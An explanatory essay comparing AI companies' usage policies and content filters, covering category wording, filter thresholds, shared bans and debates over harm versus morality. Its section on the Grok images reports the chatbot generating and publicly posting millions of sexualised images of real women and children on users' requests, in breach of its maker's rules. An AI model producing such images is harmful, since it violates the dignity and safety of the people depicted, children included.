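# How AI companies' lists of forbidden harms differ, and what the differences show about contested values

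## What the published lists are and how to compare them

Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) to the public publish lists of harms. Some lists cover what customers may not do with a company's chatbot or the model behind it. Others cover the kinds of text and images that the company's software can detect and block. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini, publish both kinds.

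The lists overlap a good deal. For example, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and SpaceXSI (the maker of Grok, formerly called xAI) all forbid the sexual exploitation of children. The lists differ on erotica for adults, political campaigning, work for the police and several other matters. When one company bans something that another doesn't mention, the two sometimes disagree about whether it is wrong. But companies also file the same ban under different headings, put it in a different document, or leave it to the criminal law, and those differences show very little about the companies' values.

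*Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, lists 26 taxonomies, none of which is a company's rules for users. A taxonomy here means the whole set of harm categories in one document or filter, and a harm category is one named entry with its definition. Some of the 26 taxonomies have three categories, and one has 20.

### Policies, filters, model statements and community standards

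A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, is the part of the contract that limits what users may do with a company's AI. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, are a contract with the user that includes the usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who submits inputs, including people using the Claude app, developers who build products on Claude, and those products' customers. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user or slow, limit or end their access. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) allows action up to suspension or termination. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), users may lose access or face unspecified "other penalties". Google enforces its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) more gradually. According to the accompanying help page, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*,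 the company notifies the user of a confirmed breach and may respond to repeated breaches by restricting the user's access to its AI products or their whole Google account.

A moderation filter is a classifier, a program that labels text or images by harm category, and it imposes no rules on anyone. OpenAI's filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 labels, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own rules, not as automatic decisions to block. According to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, developers who use Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud division offers models, can choose to block harmful content or only detect it. Meta gives developers more freedom by letting them download its filter, Llama Guard 4, and rewrite the definitions of the 14 default categories listed in Meta's *Model Cards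 & Prompt formats*. Microsoft builds four harm categories into Foundry, its platform for AI developers, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines the categories of a filter from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba.

When a filter blocks a message, the user usually gets no answer. Under Google's *Safety settings*, for instance, the request fails with an error code. The user hasn't necessarily broken any rule. Anthropic says that being blocked by its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation of its policy.

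Published statements of model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe how the model itself should answer. Users don't sign them. If the model gives an answer that the statement rules out, the company is at fault, and the remedy is better training.

Community standards are the rules a social media platform sets for what its users may post. Platforms usually remove posts that break these rules and close the accounts of repeat offenders. The standards cover many of the same subjects as the AI lists, but they concern what other people will see. Google's AI policy forbids generating harmful content as well as distributing it, so a user can break it without showing the content to anyone.

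Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, quantify the difference between policies and filters. They took 174 categories from 17 taxonomies and coded what each definition describes. Thirty were too vague to code. Of the other 144, 104 describe the model's output, 25 describe the user's intent, and 15 describe the user's condition or the effect on the user. All 14 categories in Anthropic's policy, the only usage policy in the sample, were coded as intent, and all 14 in Llama Guard were coded as output. Coding by the wording of the definitions somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since Llama Guard also checks users' prompts, but the difference is real. For example, a novelist who asks for a murder scene may trigger a violence filter without having the violent intent that a policy would forbid.

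### The texts in force

In early December 2026 these were the current policies and filters:

| Company | Document or filter | Date | How the company divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies | Effective 20 November 2026 | 5 groups of bans |
| Anthropic | Usage Policy | Effective 12 November 2026 | 15 headings for all users, plus rules for high-risk uses |
| SpaceXSI | Acceptable Use Policy | Effective 14 August 2026 | 3 headings |
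| Google | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | Last modified 17 December 2024 | 4 headings |
| AWS | Bedrock Guardrails | Rolling documentation | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct |
| OpenAI | omni-moderation | Rolling documentation | Hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual, violence, illicit |
| Microsoft | Foundry guardrails | Rolling documentation | Hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm |
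| Google | Gemini API safety settings | Rolling documentation | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous |
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | Rolling documentation | 14 categories, from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse |
| Qwen | Qwen3Guard | Report of October 2025 | Violent, non-violent illegal acts, unethical acts and others |

Google's policy is by far the oldest of the four, and was still dated 2024 in August 2026. Policies can differ just because one is older. For example, Anthropic now forbids planting web pages of disguised origin for AI systems to draw answers from. Google has no such clause, perhaps because its policy predates the concern. Companies also drop rules over time. OpenAI has logged 14 changes to its policy since February 2021, and the earliest entry clarified a ban on tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts. The current text doesn't mention that ban.

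### Four ways in which lists differ

One company's list may lack a category that another's includes. If both include it, the companies may still give it different names or scopes, or enforce it at different thresholds.

A missing category is the easiest of these to notice. Amazon's five harm filters include nothing for self-harm, and Microsoft's four include nothing for crime in general. A category missing from every list is much harder to notice, because comparing the lists doesn't reveal it. Egal and Taskin found that none of the 17 taxonomies has a category for a child who mentions that someone is hurting them. Child abuse comes up repeatedly, but as content a model must not produce or a purpose a user must not have.

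Category names are unreliable even within one company. Google defined harassment as "Negative or harmful comments targeting identity and/or protected attributes" on an older page for Gemini developers, but its *Safety and content filters*, which is for cloud customers, uses the same definition for hate speech. Counting entries can also suggest new prohibitions where a company has added none. Egal and Taskin counted 14 categories in Anthropic's policy, and the version now in force has 15. The new category covers deceptive campaigns, such as networks of fake accounts, but Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had already banned these in its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Similarly, according to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company's last rewrite introduced no new policies, although it did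 make the ban on non-consensual intimate imagery explicit.

Two taxonomies can also have a boundary difference, meaning that they use the same category name but cover different content. OpenAI, for example, defines violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and its documentation includes a single frame from a war film that scores above 0.8. AWS defines violence as glorifying physical harm or threatening to inflict it, so a bloody war film that does neither falls outside its definition. Microsoft's definition is broader than both and includes stalking and language about weapons.

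Thresholds cause the most confusion because the same word can have opposite effects. Amazon and Microsoft both let developers set a filter to Low, Medium or High. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, High is the strictest setting, blocking whatever the classifier marks as harmful with low, medium or high confidence. In Microsoft's system, High flags only the most severe content, so it is the most lenient setting except Off. A developer who moved from Amazon to Microsoft and kept every filter on High would therefore loosen all of them. Microsoft's own table labels High the most restrictive setting, apparently by mistake.

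Amazon's scale tracks how sure the classifier is that the content is harmful, while Microsoft's tracks how bad the harm is. Google, which also works by probability, gives the example that "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second sentence describes something worse. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, whereas Microsoft's default for text filters everything from medium severity upwards. The Qwen team added a "controversial" verdict between safe and unsafe, so that each developer can decide how to treat it.

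### A worked crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Amazon's and OpenAI's taxonomies are easy to match because both are short lists with brief definitions. Six of OpenAI's 13 labels are top-level categories, and the rest are subdivisions such as graphic violence.

| Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate | Same name |
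| Sexual | Sexual | Same name |
| Violence | Violence | Same name |
| Insults | Harassment | Similar definition |
| Misconduct | Illicit | Similar definition |
| (none) | Self-harm | No match |

A simple measure of overlap divides the number of entries two lists share by the number of distinct entries across both. Matched by name, Amazon's and OpenAI's lists share three entries and have 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 distinct ones, so the overlap is 3/8, or 0.375. The two companies therefore appear to worry about rather different harms.

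The definitions suggest that Amazon's and OpenAI's lists overlap more than their category names indicate. Amazon defines "insults" as demeaning, humiliating or mocking language and equates it with bullying, which is close to OpenAI's "harassment". Amazon's "misconduct" covers crime, fraud and other ways of harming people, which is close to OpenAI's "illicit". If these two pairs count as matches, the lists share five of six entries, or 0.83, and only self-harm is unmatched. The shortfall from complete overlap drops from 0.625 to about 0.17, so nearly three quarters of the apparent gap came from wording.

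The score of 0.83 depends on accepting both matches. One pairs Amazon's misconduct category with OpenAI's category for advice on illicit acts, but Amazon's includes taking advantage of a person, which may be legal. Rejecting that match leaves four shared entries out of seven, or 0.57. The table matches the violence categories only because their names agree, and given the war film, that may be the worst match of the five. AWS also lists a sixth filter, for prompt attacks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Including it lowers the two scores to 3/9 (0.33) and 5/7 (0.71). Leaving it out is also a choice, though it seems reasonable because a prompt attack is a technique and not a harm.

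Researchers who build filters routinely make such choices. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual filter for Singapore, maps several other taxonomies to its own, including that of BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 risk areas. The researchers matched BeaverTails' category for hate speech and offensive language to insults rather than hate. They put "Controversial Topics, Politics" under the lower of their two levels of misconduct and left misinformation unmatched. Another team could defend a different choice in each case.

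### Absence is not permission

Amazon's list has no filter for self-harm, the entry left over from the crosswalk, but Amazon's customers still can't freely promote it. Claude is among the models on Bedrock, and Anthropic's policy, which bans promoting suicide, expressly covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider.

A model may also refuse a request because of its training, whatever the published lists contain. In August 2026 Egal and Taskin sent test messages to six consumer chat models, none of which had a published category for a child's disclosure of abuse. When the message came from a child who wanted to keep a friend's abuse secret, all six identified the harm and refused to help hide it. They did much worse when the child mentioned their own injury in passing, so training is an inconsistent substitute for a rule. Still, because training also affects refusals, a list of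 categories isn't enough to predict how a model will behave.

Sometimes a harm is missing from a list because the company takes it more seriously than the harms listed. Google lets developers switch off its filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Child safety isn't on that list, because Google always blocks content that endangers children. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the protections that developers can't disable.

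Policies contain catch-all clauses. Google and Anthropic forbid any use that breaks applicable law, and SpaceXSI forbids content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction. SpaceXSI has no entry for hate speech, but a user in Germany who has Grok write criminal incitement to hatred still breaks its policy. A user in the United States, where the constitution protects much more of such speech, might produce the same text without breaching the clause on illegal content. OpenAI bans "illicit activities" and also reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so it can act against uses it has not listed.

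A listed prohibition may not apply to every user or purpose. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to specific partners, and Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

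## What nearly every company forbids

The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI agree most closely on serious crimes. All four forbid child sexual abuse material, terrorism, intimate images made without the subject's consent, fraud and malicious hacking. Three of the four also name weapons that could cause mass casualties. But the wording varies a good deal, which matters in borderline cases.

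### The wording of six bans

| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Abuse material, grooming, sextortion, sexual role-play involving minors | The same, plus sexualised minors in fiction and advice on concealing abuse | Content that "relates to" child sexual abuse or exploitation | "Sexualizing or exploiting children" |
| Terrorism | "terrorism or violence" | Inciting, promoting or facilitating it, or giving material support | Facilitating "violent extremism or terrorism" | "pro-terrorist activities" |
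| Weapons | Conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive | Weapons of any kind, with extra detail on biological, chemical and nuclear ones | Not named | Biological, chemical and "weapons of mass destruction" |
| Intimate images without consent | "non-consensual intimate content" | The images, threats to share them, and tools for making them | Facilitating "non-consensual intimate imagery" | "Undressing or nudifying real persons"; pornographic likenesses |
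| Fraud | Deceit, fraud, scams, impersonation | Scams, phishing, fake documents, pyramid schemes, predatory lending | Frauds, scams and "other deceptive actions" | Defrauding, scamming, phishing, forgery |
| Hacking | Breaching another's system; "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Unauthorised access, malware, denial-of-service attacks | Malware, phishing, disrupting others' services | "hacking" |

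The policies differ most on weapons. A user who asks for help designing a rifle breaks both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, unless the company has granted an exception. SpaceXSI's policy probably allows the same request if the rifle is legal and the user doesn't mean to hurt anyone. Google's policy doesn't mention weapons, although developers can't switch off Gemini's protections against dangerous ones. OpenAI also bans using its services for weapons "procurement", even when the purchase is legal, while for ordinary weapons Anthropic bans only illegal purchases. If the policies are read literally, a hunter who asks which rifle to buy breaks OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's.

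The bans on child sexual abuse differ in how they treat fiction. Anthropic forbids sexualising minors in fictional settings, and OpenAI forbids sexual role-play that involves them. Both companies count anyone under 18 as a minor. Google and SpaceXSI give no age and don't mention fiction. Google's phrase "relates to" is so broad that it could include a leaflet that teaches school staff to recognise abuse, though the company's exception for educational uses presumably allows it.

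In the four policies, child sexual abuse is also the only harm that any company promises to report to an outside body. OpenAI and SpaceXSI report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, and Anthropic reports to unspecified "relevant authorities".

Anthropic's rule on intimate images also bans tools for making them, so a programmer who uses Claude to build an undressing app breaks the policy before anyone has made a picture. SpaceXSI's clause doesn't mention consent, but it is listed as an example of violating someone's privacy, so it probably doesn't apply when the person pictured has agreed.

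Anthropic's rules on hacking depend on whether the system's owner has given permission. A security tester may attack a client's network if the client has authorised it. SpaceXSI bans "hacking" without defining it, so the same tester can't tell from its policy whether the work is allowed.

### How widely companies share the bans

Researchers began counting these restrictions systematically in 2024. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Klyman read every policy line by line to list the prohibited uses, then reread them all to mark which policies contained each one. Two clauses counted as the same restriction only if their wording was nearly identical. The final list had 127 restrictions.

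All 30 policies banned content that violates the law. When Klyman grouped similar restrictions, the most common specific bans were on misinformation and harassment, with 26 policies each, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children, with 21 each. Only seven policies mentioned weapons.

Most of the 127 restrictions were much rarer. The 18 developers that kept their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private had an average of 20 restrictions each, and the 12 that published their weights averaged 24.5. That is about 654 in total, so each restriction was shared by roughly five developers on average. The strict matching rule lowers this figure, because two companies that banned the same thing in different words could count as having different restrictions.

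*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) covers fewer companies in more detail. The researchers coded 16 policies from nine developers, combined into 13 sets, along with eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China. They arranged the risks in a hierarchy, with 314 specific risks at the bottom and 45 broader categories one level up.

Four of those 45 categories appeared in all 13 sets: harassment, other crimes, and two that concern privacy. Three more were missing from just one set each: celebrating suffering, monetised sexual content, and child sexual abuse, which the Chinese company Baidu didn't mention. Four categories appeared in only two companies' policies, and two in only one company's.

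Companies that forbid the same category of harm often disagree about what it includes. Every set of policies forbade harassment, for example, but *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* lists 11 forms of it, such as bullying, trolling and publishing someone's private details, and no company named more than six. The total of 314 risks also partly reflects how the researchers counted. For privacy and discrimination, they combined each type of act with each type of data or protected characteristic, which produced 132 of the 314.

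Klyman found bans on harm to children in 70% of policies, while AIR 2024 found bans on child sexual abuse in 92% of its policy sets. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. AIR 2024 left out companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, whose policies were too general to add new categories. Short, general policies are the most likely to cover child abuse only through their ban on illegal content.

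More recent comparisons also find a small common core. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of five providers in November 2025: the four in the table above and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. All five covered four of the 15 categories, namely illegal activity, child safety, violence or hate, and abuse of the provider's own platform.

Some of the gaps in that comparison are doubtful. Davidson and colleagues list only Anthropic and OpenAI as banning weapons, but SpaceXSI's policy of January 2025 already forbade developing biological and chemical weapons. They also leave Google's entry blank for attacks on computer systems, although Google forbids malware. The researchers started from Anthropic's clauses and matched the other companies' terms to them, which may make shorter policies seem to forbid less than they do.

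Developers that let people download their models also share some core prohibitions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the rules for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. All five restrict harm, lawbreaking and deception, but their other restrictions vary. DeepSeek's include military use, for instance, and Stable Diffusion's include medical and legal uses.

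Companies also agree that users are responsible when something goes wrong. For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues had two people code the terms of each of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six services banned illegal and harmful content, made users solely responsible for both their prompts and the model's outputs, and accepted no liability.

### The Grok images

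In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in real photographs. Interest surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok and owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

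The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from an 11-day period, which implies more than 23,000 such images over the whole period. Because the estimate rests on 101 cases, its margin of error is roughly a fifth either way. The Center also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so the total isn't a count of illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, which the sample can't show.

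SpaceXSI already had a clear rule against "the sexualization or exploitation of children" but failed to enforce it. Grok's images of minors apparently violated the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). The rules on adults were vaguer. The policy banned violating people's privacy and depicting them "in a pornographic manner", but it didn't mention undressing, and a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't obviously pornographic.

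Strictly speaking, the users broke the policy, because a usage policy binds only users. As Pandit and colleagues note, X repeated that users alone were responsible for the outputs. But Grok made the images and published them from its own account, and refusing would have prevented both.

X tightened its controls in stages, limiting image generation to paying users on 8 January and saying the following week that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million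 sexualized images*. Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

By August 2026 SpaceXSI's policy explicitly banned undressing real people. The ban now clearly covers adults, but a clearer rule wouldn't have protected the children, since the old one already covered them. The Center measured only Grok, so its figures don't show how often other companies' image generators would have complied with the same requests.

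Governments have responded with rules for the companies. Vergnolle reports that the European Union's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. In the United Kingdom, the regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. The British government then proposed offences covering "nudification" apps and an amendment requiring all chatbot providers to meet duties on illegal content, according to *X marks the spot* by the law firm Macfarlanes.

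### Shared morals or shared law

Companies may agree on these bans because the people who write them hold similar moral views, or because the companies face similar criminal laws. If every company adopted a ban even where no law required it, that would be good evidence for the moral explanation.

Much of the evidence suggests that the law explains this agreement instead. More than 40 of the 127 restrictions in Klyman's survey concern potentially illegal content, which Klyman attributes partly to developers' wish to reduce their liability. SpaceXSI lists every harm in the table above except weapons under the heading "Comply with the law". Companies also agree less about conduct that can be legal. Biological weapons are illegal almost everywhere, but designing rifles can be a lawful business, and only two of the four companies forbid it.

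Policies follow national law too. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found that only DeepSeek and Baidu banned disrupting social order, and that both companies' policies covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's rules for generative AI.

Klyman's survey covers 30 developers, 19 of them headquartered in the United States, where misinformation is mostly legal. Yet 26 of the policies banned misinformation, while only 21 mentioned harm to children, which hardly anyone considers less serious. Klyman suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. If so, a ban that goes beyond the law may just reflect fear of bad publicity. Davidson and colleagues found a ban on misinformation in only three of the five sets of terms they studied.

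Although celebrating suffering is often legal, 12 of the 13 sets of rules in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* forbade it. But the paper grouped several different rules under that category. Mistral, a French company, banned denying the Holocaust, which is a crime in France. DeepSeek and Baidu banned whitewashing acts of war or aggression, and the Canadian company Cohere banned belittling victims.

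AIR 2024 also found that companies' policies include more risk categories than government regulations do. This is compatible with the legal explanation, because the government documents in the study were mainly rules on AI and data protection. They didn't include the criminal codes that already punish fraud, terrorism and child sexual abuse, so the comparison can't show that companies' bans on those crimes go beyond the law.

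Bans on intimate images made without consent have spread quickly. Of the nine developers in AIR 2024, only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specified non-consensual nudity. All four companies in the table now do. Legal risk may be part of the reason. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) reports that US courts have largely upheld state laws against disclosing such images, but argues that the justification for these laws fails when no real person is depicted. SpaceXSI's clause has the same limit, since it protects only "real persons". Products also matter, because a developer whose model writes only text has less reason to mention images. The Grok scandal can't fully explain the spread, since Google named these images in its policy a year earlier.

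X's response to that scandal is mixed evidence. X said it would stop Grok's public account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing for all users, even where such images are legal. But it also announced a block on generating them that would apply only where they are illegal, according to the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The second measure is hard to explain if X considered the images wrong everywhere. SpaceXSI's later ban on undressing people applies regardless of local law, but the company adopted it after several governments had begun investigating.

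The law therefore explains the common core better than a moral consensus among companies does. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because legislatures criminalised child sexual abuse largely on moral grounds. Companies might well have banned it without legal pressure, but they all operate in countries where it was already a crime.

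## Misconduct: illegal, harmful or merely wrong

Most moderation filters have a category for general wrongdoing, alongside narrower ones such as violence and hate. Amazon calls it misconduct, OpenAI illicit content and Google dangerous content, while Meta and Qwen divide it into several categories. The names reflect three different tests of whether an act is wrong: whether it breaks the law, harms someone or violates a shared moral norm. Shoplifting is wrong by all three. Many acts are wrong by only one or two, and the filters differ most on those.

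### What each filter covers

| Category | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: misconduct | Crime; harming, defrauding or taking advantage of someone | Law, harm and perhaps morality |
| OpenAI: illicit | Advice on committing "illicit acts" | Law, perhaps morality |
| OpenAI: illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon | Law, perhaps morality |
| Meta: violent, non-violent and sex-related crimes | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing these crimes | Law |
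| Meta: specialized advice | Financial, medical or legal advice; claims that dangerous things are safe | Harm |
| Google: dangerous content | Promoting, facilitating or encouraging harmful acts | Harm |
| Qwen: non-violent illegal acts | Guidance on hacking, making drugs, stealing and similar acts | Law |
| Qwen: unethical acts | "Any immoral or unethical content or acts" | Morality |

Amazon's category is the broadest of those that mention crime. AWS defines misconduct as seeking or providing information about criminal activity, or about "harming, defrauding, or taking advantage of a person, group or institution". Either part is enough, so the definition covers a user who wants to talk a lonely relative into an unfair but legal loan. Read literally, it also covers a trade union planning a lawful strike, because a strike harms the employer. Developers may also miss the definition, because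 AWS's technical reference, *GuardrailContentFilter*, lists misconduct as a setting but defines only hate, insults, sexual content and violence.

The word "illicit" can mean either illegal or contrary to custom. OpenAI doesn't specify which it means, though its one example, "how to shoplift", suggests crime. The category covers content that gives advice, but "how to shoplift" only asks for it, so OpenAI presumably wants to flag questions as well as answers. The subcategory illicit/violent covers only content that is already illicit, so it should exclude a question about buying a rifle legally. Both labels work only on text, so a photographed page of instructions for burglars, sent without any text, scores zero.

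Unlike Meta's crime categories, its category for specialized advice doesn't depend on the law. Telling a friend how to treat a fever is usually legal, and the risk is that the advice is bad. OpenAI addresses this risk in its usage policy instead of its filter, by forbidding customers to offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence without involving a licensed professional.

Google's definition for Gemini developers doesn't mention the law at all, and Google doesn't define "harmful".

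Qwen separates illegal acts from unethical ones more explicitly than the other companies do. Its definition of unethical acts, reproduced by the AI hosting company FriendliAI, includes discrimination, insults, threats, defamation, extremism and other behaviour that is unethical "while not illegal". But threats are crimes in most countries, and defamation can be a crime in China, where Qwen is based. A developer who blocked content in Qwen's illegal category but allowed content in its unethical category might let criminal threats through.

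Microsoft's filter has no equivalent. Its broad violence category partly overlaps with crime, and Microsoft offers a separate detector for copyrighted text, but none of the filter's four harm categories covers ordinary theft, fraud or drug dealing.

### Shoplifting, an affair and a banned protest

Suppose one user asks how to shoplift, another asks how to hide an affair, and a third asks how to organise a peaceful protest in a country that bans protests. The table shows whether each company's wording covers each request. A classifier may behave differently from what the wording implies, because it learns from labelled examples as well as from a published definition.

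| Company | Shoplifting | Hiding an affair | Banned protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Arguably, as harming or taking advantage of a person | Yes, if protesting is a crime |
| OpenAI | Yes, its own example | Unclear | Yes, if "illicit" means illegal |
| Meta | Yes | Only where adultery is a crime | Yes, if protesting is a crime |
| Google | Probably, as a harmful act | Arguably | Probably not |
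| Qwen | Yes, as stealing | Yes, as an unethical act | Yes, as an illegal act |
| Microsoft | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Adultery is legal in most countries but still a crime in some, including Pakistan and the Philippines, and in several US states, so whether Meta's wording covers it depends on local law. People do call affairs "illicit", but OpenAI probably didn't have them in mind when it used the word. Qwen's category for unethical acts fits best, since many people consider affairs immoral whatever their legal status. Qwen's intermediate verdict, "controversial", also seems suitable, because it is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is disputed.

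The protest causes the opposite problem, because a filter that tests for illegality may help to enforce a repressive law. Google's harm test wouldn't flag the organiser. Qwen's category for political topics doesn't apply here, because it concerns false information. None of the definitions that mention crime specifies which country's law counts. If a company in California trains a filter mainly on American examples, the filter may treat the protest as lawful even though the user could go to prison for it.

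Usage policies are clearer about jurisdiction, which makes them harsher on the organiser. Anthropic forbids users to violate any applicable law "in your jurisdiction", so planning the banned march with Claude breaks its policy. The same policy forbids using Claude to find content for a government to censor, or to discourage legitimate political participation through deception or intimidation, but its catch-all clause on applicable law also binds the people being censored. The clause contains no exception for peaceful protesters, though Anthropic may never enforce it against them.

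### The harm principle and legal moralism

Philosophers have long disputed whether immorality alone can justify a ban or only harm can. The British philosopher John Stuart Mill defended the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, whether physical or moral, isn't a sufficient reason.

Mill's best argument is that people who ban what they disapprove of are often mistaken. Individuals usually know more about their own lives than officials do and care more about how those lives turn out. Majorities also confuse disgust with evidence. Until 1967, for example, men in England could go to prison for having consensual sex with other men in private. If lawmakers have to identify a victim before they ban something, they can't ban it just because it disgusts them.

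Legal moralism is the view that the law may enforce morality even when an immoral act harms nobody. The British judge Patrick Devlin defended it in a 1959 lecture, arguing that shared morals hold a society together, so the law may protect them as it protects the state from treason. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that private immorality makes societies fall apart.

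Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, later gave a stronger argument that doesn't need such evidence. Moore holds that wrongdoers deserve punishment, so an act's wrongness is always a reason to make it a crime, although respect for liberty may outweigh that reason. This view fits some laws that almost everyone supports but that are hard to explain without appealing to morality. Many countries, for instance, punish people who mutilate a corpse, even if the dead person had no relatives and nobody else would ever have found out.

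A follower of Mill could say that the dead still have interests, but that stretches the idea of harm a long way. Mill also had to narrow the idea. Someone who wins a job leaves the other candidates worse off, but Mill didn't think those candidates had a right to complain. If only wrongful harms count, applying the harm principle requires a moral view about what people owe one another. Amazon's definition isn't limited to wrongful harms, so it covers the lawful strike.

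The harm principle gives fairly clear answers about the shoplifter and the protester, but the affair is harder. Mill thought that breaking a definite obligation to another person was not a private matter, so a deceived spouse might count as a victim. But he also thought that society shouldn't always intervene when someone causes harm, because intervening may do more damage. A legal moralist has a reason to discourage the affair even if the spouse never learns of it and never suffers.

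Both theories are mainly about coercion, and a company that declines to answer a question coerces nobody, so it needs less justification for a rule than a state does. But companies' rules still raise the same question of whether anyone is wronged, especially when they go beyond the law.

### Academic dishonesty

OpenAI bans academic dishonesty without arguing for the rule. It lists the ban under "Empower people", after a sentence that forbids deceiving people or interfering with "their ability to get an education". The victims under that sentence could include the school that receives a dishonest essay, the classmates who compete against it, and the student, who learns less. If the rule is meant to protect the student, it is paternalistic, meaning that it protects people from their own choices. Mill would have objected to such a rule for adults.

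Anthropic forbids users to plagiarise or to submit "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". It treats both as kinds of fraud, listing them alongside pyramid schemes and counterfeit goods. The victim is presumably whoever receives the work. The clause also applies outside education, so an employee who passes off a report written by Claude as their own may break it.

The other two companies have no entry for cheating at school, but their rules cover much of the same conduct. SpaceXSI forbids misleading others about the use of AI. Google forbids trying to deceive people by claiming that a human alone created AI content. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay as their own work therefore breaks all four companies' rules, and only the label is unique to OpenAI.

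The law explains little of this. Students who cheat rarely commit a crime, although England made it an offence in 2022 to sell essays to them. OpenAI's rule is hard to apply, partly because schools disagree about what is dishonest. Some let students edit their essays with AI and others forbid it, so the same request can break OpenAI's policy at one school and not at another. OpenAI often can't tell which school's rules apply.

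### Real-money gambling

The companies differ more clearly on gambling. OpenAI forbids "real money gambling", whereas Anthropic and SpaceXSI don't mention it. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't specify whether the ban covers placing bets, asking for tips or building a betting site. Its *commerce policies*, which govern what merchants may sell through its products, more specifically exclude services for wagering money or valuable items, such as online casinos, sports betting and games that pay out cash. The usage policy may be broader.

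The only reason OpenAI gives for its gambling rule is the general statement at the top of its list that everyone has a right to safety and security. Betting is legal in Britain and much of the United States, so the rule goes beyond the law there. It most obviously protects gamblers, although their families can also suffer.

Mill discussed almost exactly this case in *On Liberty*. He thought society must tolerate gambling, and people must be free to consult one another about anything they are free to do. But he couldn't decide whether people should be free to run a gambling house, because its owner profits from encouraging others to gamble. By that reasoning, OpenAI has a better reason to keep casinos out of its shopping service than to stop an adult from asking ChatGPT about a horse race.

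The rule is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's treatment of other financial risks. OpenAI requires human review of automated financial decisions, but it doesn't forbid using ChatGPT to help choose volatile shares or cryptocurrencies, which can also wipe out people's savings. Perhaps OpenAI wants to avoid the cost of complying with gambling laws that vary from place to place, but it hasn't said so.

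### Animal cruelty

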